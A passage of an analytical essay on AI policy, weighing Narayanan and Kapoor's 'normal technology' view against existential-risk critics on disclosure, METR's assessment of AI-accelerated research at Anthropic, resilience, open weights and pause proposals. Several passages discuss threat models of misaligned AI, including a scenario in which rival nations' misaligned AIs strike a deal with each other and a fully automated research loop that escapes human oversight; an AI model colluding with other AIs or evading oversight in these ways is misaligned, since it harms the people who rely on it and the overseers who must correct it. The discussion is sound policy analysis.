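This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor propose. They also want transparency rules now and use the same term, "evidence-seeking policies". The criticism better fits a 2024 proposal in which Narayanan and 16 other researchers called for evidence-based AI policy and set out four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues found the milestones "unworkably vague" and complained that the proposal did not disclose industry ties held by five of the 17 researchers, not including Narayanan.

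The same 17 researchers and three others made more specific recommendations in 2025. They wanted companies to disclose their safety practices to the public as well as governments, and outside testers to state whether the developer had paid them and how much access they had. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used uncertainty to delay regulation. They also pointed to if-then rules, under which a government decides in advance how to respond if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about whether the evidence will appear can still agree on such a rule.

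The objection does apply to Narayanan and Kapoor on substantive rules, which remain in dispute. They demand strong justification for restrictions, but much of the evidence that could justify them belongs to the companies they would bind. If disclosure rules are weak, that evidence may never become public, and its absence will continue to count against restrictions. A government that postpones restrictions without requiring disclosure follows only the part of the proposal that suits the industry.

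### Telling the two futures apart

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the two worldviews to persist because their differences are "unlikely to be empirically resolved". Gathering evidence can still be a first-rate goal, partly because evidence is useful whenever it changes a decision, and officials make many decisions that don't depend on the whole dispute. A regulator can learn how often criminals use AI for fraud without forming a view on superintelligence. Many officials also belong to neither camp, so results that don't change either camp's view may still persuade them.

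The difficulty remains for misalignment. By calling it a speculative risk, Narayanan and Kapoor imply that research could settle whether the danger is real. If it can, research could settle much of what divides the camps, and Narayanan and Kapoor are too pessimistic about consensus. If it can't, they have less reason to treat research as the main response to the danger.

Both sides are looking for evidence that would distinguish the two futures, and they announced in their joint statement that they were working on metrics together. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor described plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system that shows when agents have become capable enough to transform a particular field. They think such capability is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. A warning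 would therefore test their view, because if large effects followed quickly, the barriers outside the laboratory would be weaker than they think.

They have also begun what they call open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, messy task in the real world while researchers follow what it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe the first experiment by CRUX, a group of 17 researchers, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. An agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, and a person had to step in for one. The researchers saw a risk that people would use agents to flood the store with spam, and told Apple a month before publishing the result. A single success can warn a company of a problem before it becomes common, though it can't show how reliable agents are.

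Evidence about recursive self-improvement is especially important because Narayanan concedes that such improvement could upset the normal-technology framework. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published relevant evidence in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speedup was 1.4 times.

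Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes these results to suggest that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend continues. Narayanan had drawn a much calmer conclusion in September from Anthropic's chart of how far it had automated its work. He distinguishes between delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion, and argues that none of these implies the next. He notes that companies whose AI writes nearly all their code still need software engineers and ship products only moderately faster.

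If METR's estimate is right, AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic, which is the fourth item on Narayanan's list. The estimate doesn't settle the last two items. It also relies on a benchmark index, and Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that benchmarks exaggerate real-world usefulness. That objection is weaker here than it would be for law or medicine, because self-improvement requires AI to be useful only for AI research. But benchmark gains still don't prove that AI can do all of that research without people.

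Narayanan thinks people can stay in control as long as they oversee the research process at enough points, and a fully closed loop could remove those points. He therefore considers the closed loop a more important and more workable target for regulation than computing-power thresholds. Existential-risk writers might accept this conclusion. It could become an if-then rule the camps agree on, even though they disagree about whether a company will ever trigger it.

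### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator could enforce such a rule only if it knew how companies conduct their research. METR's work is an early attempt to let outsiders find this out. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

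Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to give its broadest conclusions about risk, but the public largely has to take them on trust. OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in November 2026. It too can redact confidential information, and it can also ask for delays in publication.

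Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is skeptical of the arrangement. He describes METR as close to the industry it monitors, and notes that Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A finding that Anthropic's research is accelerating could well appeal to investors.

However, METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk. In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A government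 with a rule tied to that threshold would have needed to know this in July.

Casper and colleagues suggest that companies publish redacted safety documents and give regulators the full text. That would protect trade secrets from competitors, but it needs a law and officials who can understand what they receive. Laws of this kind can also have gaps. OpenAI disclosed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the European reporting duty has significant limits and that similar incidents could go unreported unless officials interpret the duty in light of its purpose, so this disclosure does not prove that the duty works.

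## Resilience and the dispute over restricting access to AI

Monitoring and disclosure will not reveal every danger in time, so Narayanan and Kapoor also want society to cope better with the dangers they miss. They call this resilience and treat it as the main defense against catastrophic risks from AI. The idea comes from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who define resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient system can change a great deal after a shock as long as it keeps its core functions and values.

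Marchant and Stevens place resilience among four ways to govern a new technology. With risk analysis, regulators estimate the dangers in advance and write rules to match. With precaution, they restrict the technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it afterwards. Resilience also deals with harm after it has begun, though most of the preparation has to come earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly, because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. They think liability does better, but it is often unclear what caused a loss, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work.

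In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the idea of resilience to shocks that may or may not lead to harm, such as the theft of a company's model or the release of a powerful open-weight one. A resilient society would make harm after such a shock less likely and less severe. Counting an open-weight release as a shock is slightly awkward, because they also recommend open-weight releases as a way to build resilience.

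### What resilience would involve

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as the free press and fair labor markets
- building the capacity for good policy and technical defenses, for example through transparency requirements, international cooperation and public understanding of AI
- preparing for particular harms, for example with early warning systems, defenses against known risks and incentives for defenders to adopt AI
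- spreading AI and authority over it, through competition, open model releases, wide access to AI for defense, and several regulators instead of one.

Everything except the last group is no-regret in their sense. The last group is the one that could backfire if superintelligence comes.

At least one of the no-regret measures, encouraging defenders to adopt AI, could do harm if the AI is misaligned, because it means letting AI systems work on the software of banks, hospitals and power grids. Alexander, in his reply for the AI Futures Project, argues that there is no defense if the attackers' and the defenders' AIs are both misaligned. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other, and the two AIs make a deal with each other. Alexander adds in a footnote that defense might work if only some AIs were misaligned, but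 he worries that all of them will be without a concerted effort.

The objection does not apply to most of the list. A company that checks orders for synthetic DNA or a hospital that updates its software makes an attack harder whether or not anyone's AI is trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor also want defenders to give any AI only the access it needs. Their list does not make this a condition of adopting AI for defense, though on the superintelligence view it probably should.

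### Openness and the ability to change course

The advice to spread AI cautiously depends on governments being able to change course. Some of these policies are easy enough to reverse. A legislature can merge two regulators or stop subsidizing competitors. It can also forbid further open-weight releases, but it can't take back models that have already been released.

As an invented example, suppose that testing a new model for a few months before release means losing 2 units of benefits, and that the tests would catch half of all dangerous models. If a dangerous open-weight model does 100 units of damage, the tests are worth the delay whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 4%. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers and can shut it off as soon as problems appear, the damage might be only 10 units, and the tests are worth the delay only if that chance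 is above 40%.

Each open release is therefore a bet that the model is not too dangerous to spread. The added risk is small when models of similar ability are already public, and much larger when the model is well ahead of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be cautious could cover this difference, but they don't say what evidence should stop a release. Without such a rule, a government that is ready to change course could still fail to see the need until after a dangerous model has been released.

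Alexander doubts that spreading AI helps governments respond. If officials wanted to tighten financial sanctions quickly after a large terrorist attack, he asks, would this be easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies? A few banks are easier to direct, but the failure of any one of them does more damage. Spreading AI could likewise help society survive a failure while making it harder for officials to order a change. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal needs both resilience and government control, because their case for openness relies on the government's ability to reverse it.

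### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that restrictions on access are hard to enforce. Many organizations publish their code, data and training methods, so the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. States can easily afford even the most expensive training. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost, so monitoring the data centers used for training is becoming less practical. Criminals can ignore licensing rules. They conclude that lasting restrictions would need unprecedented international cooperation and increasingly harsh measures at home.

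They also think restrictions would make failures worse. If most products shared a few models, attackers could exploit a single flaw in many products, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A government that relies on keeping AI in few hands is poorly prepared if someone leaks a model or an adversary learns to train its own. Concentration also limits safety research, because only the staff of a few companies can study the most advanced systems closely.

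Narayanan and Kapoor apply the term nonproliferation to product design as well as law. One example is making a model "forget" abilities that serve both attack and defense. They argue that when developers make models useless for tasks such as finding software bugs, defenders lose a tool that determined attackers can train for themselves. Another example is a chatbot that reads a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. This takes a safety decision away from users and gives the AI more private data and more authority. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with limited exceptions, such measures make AI systems more powerful and so add to the danger the measures are meant to reduce.

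Alexander replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are criticizing a policy almost nobody proposes. His group does not want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, and he says most attempts to regulate AI safety have included exemptions for open-source projects. He expects corporate AI to become dangerous long before open models do, so he argues that rules for the largest companies and treaties between countries would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control.

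Exempting open models is a good answer to the charge that restrictions must favor the largest firms. But Narayanan and Kapoor estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, so the exemption would soon cover systems as capable as the ones that had prompted the rules.

### The exchange with Derek Thompson

That estimate comes from a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson accepted the normal-technology view of jobs because unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in occupations that seemed easy to automate. But he rejected it for cyberattacks and biological weapons. He argued that AI develops abilities its makers don't foresee, and that this could justify "extraordinary" rules that keep companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

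In the reply, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published, Kapoor and Narayanan name three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, not harm that has occurred.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

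These are matters of degree, and the more of them an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and think it could give defenders time to prepare. They call export controls on chips "modest" and say reasonable people can disagree about them. This position is softer than the one in their 2025 essay, which listed export controls as an example of the nonproliferation policies governments should reject. They still doubt that such controls keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for more than a few months.

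Narayanan and Kapoor describe two precedents. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. The second precedent is software that searches for security flaws automatically, for example by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it crashes. These tools have long been far better at this than unaided people, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders know their own systems better.

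Both precedents favor openness, but not to the same degree. The history of encryption shows that a government can restrict a technology by mistake and later correct itself. Someone who worries about open-weight models could draw the opposite lesson, since a release cannot be undone. The flaw-finding tools are closer to AI, but they do not plan and carry out attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier transition was painful. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Government action might have reduced the harm.

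For cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI-assisted tests of the defenses of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for people who report security flaws, including flaws outside technology companies' products. For biological weapons, they would screen synthetic biology orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds using AI, so that officials can find the gaps. Most of these steps would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

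In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the argument about jobs relies on slow adoption, while an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before using AI to cause harm. Safety therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. If their theory of slow adoption is right, that is bad for safety, because the defenders include the kinds of organizations that adopt new technology slowly. A small hospital may take years to install a tool that a criminal can use the day it appears. They expect these organizations to be at real risk and do not think the transition will be smooth by default.

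Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have done little to build resilience. Even on measures both camps support, such as transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers, they had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. Narayanan and Kapoor understand why restriction is attractive but would rather repair the ordinary policy process. They warn that a government that fails to do so may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

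Narayanan and Kapoor judge restriction by how it would probably work in practice, with evasion and leaks. They should judge resilience the same way, with delays and missing money, and their comparison is weaker because they don't. This doesn't mean restriction is better. Delaying access by a few months achieves very little unless hospitals use the time to fix their systems, so a government that restricts access has even more reason to pay for defenses.

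### Agreement for opposite reasons

Some critics who reject Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis accept much of their advice. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post that also appeared on the forum LessWrong, the blogger oliviahelens argues that AI is unlike any earlier technology because it acts on the world with something like a mind. She still allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, reasoning that if AI is this dangerous, it is even more important not to slow down defenses while adversaries improve their attacks.

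Support from people with opposite premises is encouraging for a supposedly robust policy, but it mainly shows that both sides find the policy acceptable. A robust policy also has to work in both futures, and two people can agree on a policy that fails in one of them. The agreement here is also partial. oliviahelens wants the United States and its allies to keep control of AI's direction, and sees the release of highly capable open models as one way that more people could gain access to biological weapons. Those views fit well with funding defenses but poorly with open releases. oliviahelens leaves decentralization for a separate debate, so the post most clearly supports the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor already call no-regret.

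### Slowing AI down

Several recent proposals would slow the most advanced AI for everyone. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out principles for legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them, starting with risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. These three gather evidence, and both camps already support something close to them. The rest of the plan consists of restrictions. Amodei would have a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and would let the government block risky training. The government could then respond to a bad test result with a ban, so whether a measure only gathers evidence or also restricts AI depends partly on what the law does with the evidence.

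The waiting period does fairly well on Kapoor and Narayanan's three criteria. It is precautionary, but a legislature would have to pass it. It restricts the company whose own system might escape control, rather than an innocent third party such as a toolmaker whose tool a criminal misuses. If AI is normal technology, a short wait inside the laboratory should do the public little harm, because customers can use the new model in the meantime. The law would also slow the fully automated research loop, which Narayanan had called a better target for regulation than computing power. His comment came before Amodei's plan, so it is not an endorsement.

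According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a wait of only 14 days and has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is harmless but far too short from the point of view of Lifland (2026), who replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

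Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, had published its own plan, *AI 2040*, in July. It recommends that governments delay superintelligence by a decade, from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan but is not listed as an author, explains how the delay would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centers that each side can inspect. They would raise a shared limit on AI's abilities, then pause at about the level of the best human experts while researchers worked on alignment.

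The plan is less centralized than the nonproliferation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he opposed any monopoly on AI and said that slower, more open research would let other companies and countries catch up. Each country would regulate its own companies. The plan is also meant to be reversible. If the deal collapsed, governments would destroy the data centers built under it, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power. The remaining conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor is over the weights, because a government can't inspect or pause a model that anyone can run at home.

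The two sides also disagree about whether such a deal could work. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. Alexander thinks chips are such a bottleneck, because a few companies design them and a few factories make them. He reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. He concedes that control would become impossible once a university-sized computer could train a dangerous model. Both sides expect restrictions to wear away, but Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to take months, and Alexander expects it to take at least a decade.

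The estimate of a few months describes how quickly others catch up while the leaders race ahead, so it does not refute the plan. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. If he is right, slowing the leaders would slow the followers too. But the deal needs far more political cooperation than a domestic law, and the plan's authors put the chance of anything like it happening at only 5% to 20%. Even under the plan, Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15%.

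Alexander says that if AI turns out to be ordinary, he would be wrong about everything and "none of this really matters". A robust policy needs a better answer, because governments would have taken control of an industry's essential hardware and limited its research to prevent a danger that never existed, and such powers are easy to abuse and hard to give up. The loss of growth might be smaller than it seems. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI were frozen at today's level, it would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor also have reason to expect a modest loss, because they hold that society absorbs new abilities much more slowly than laboratories produce them. If they are right, people could keep benefiting from existing systems for years during a pause, and the stronger objections to the plan concern political power and enforcement.
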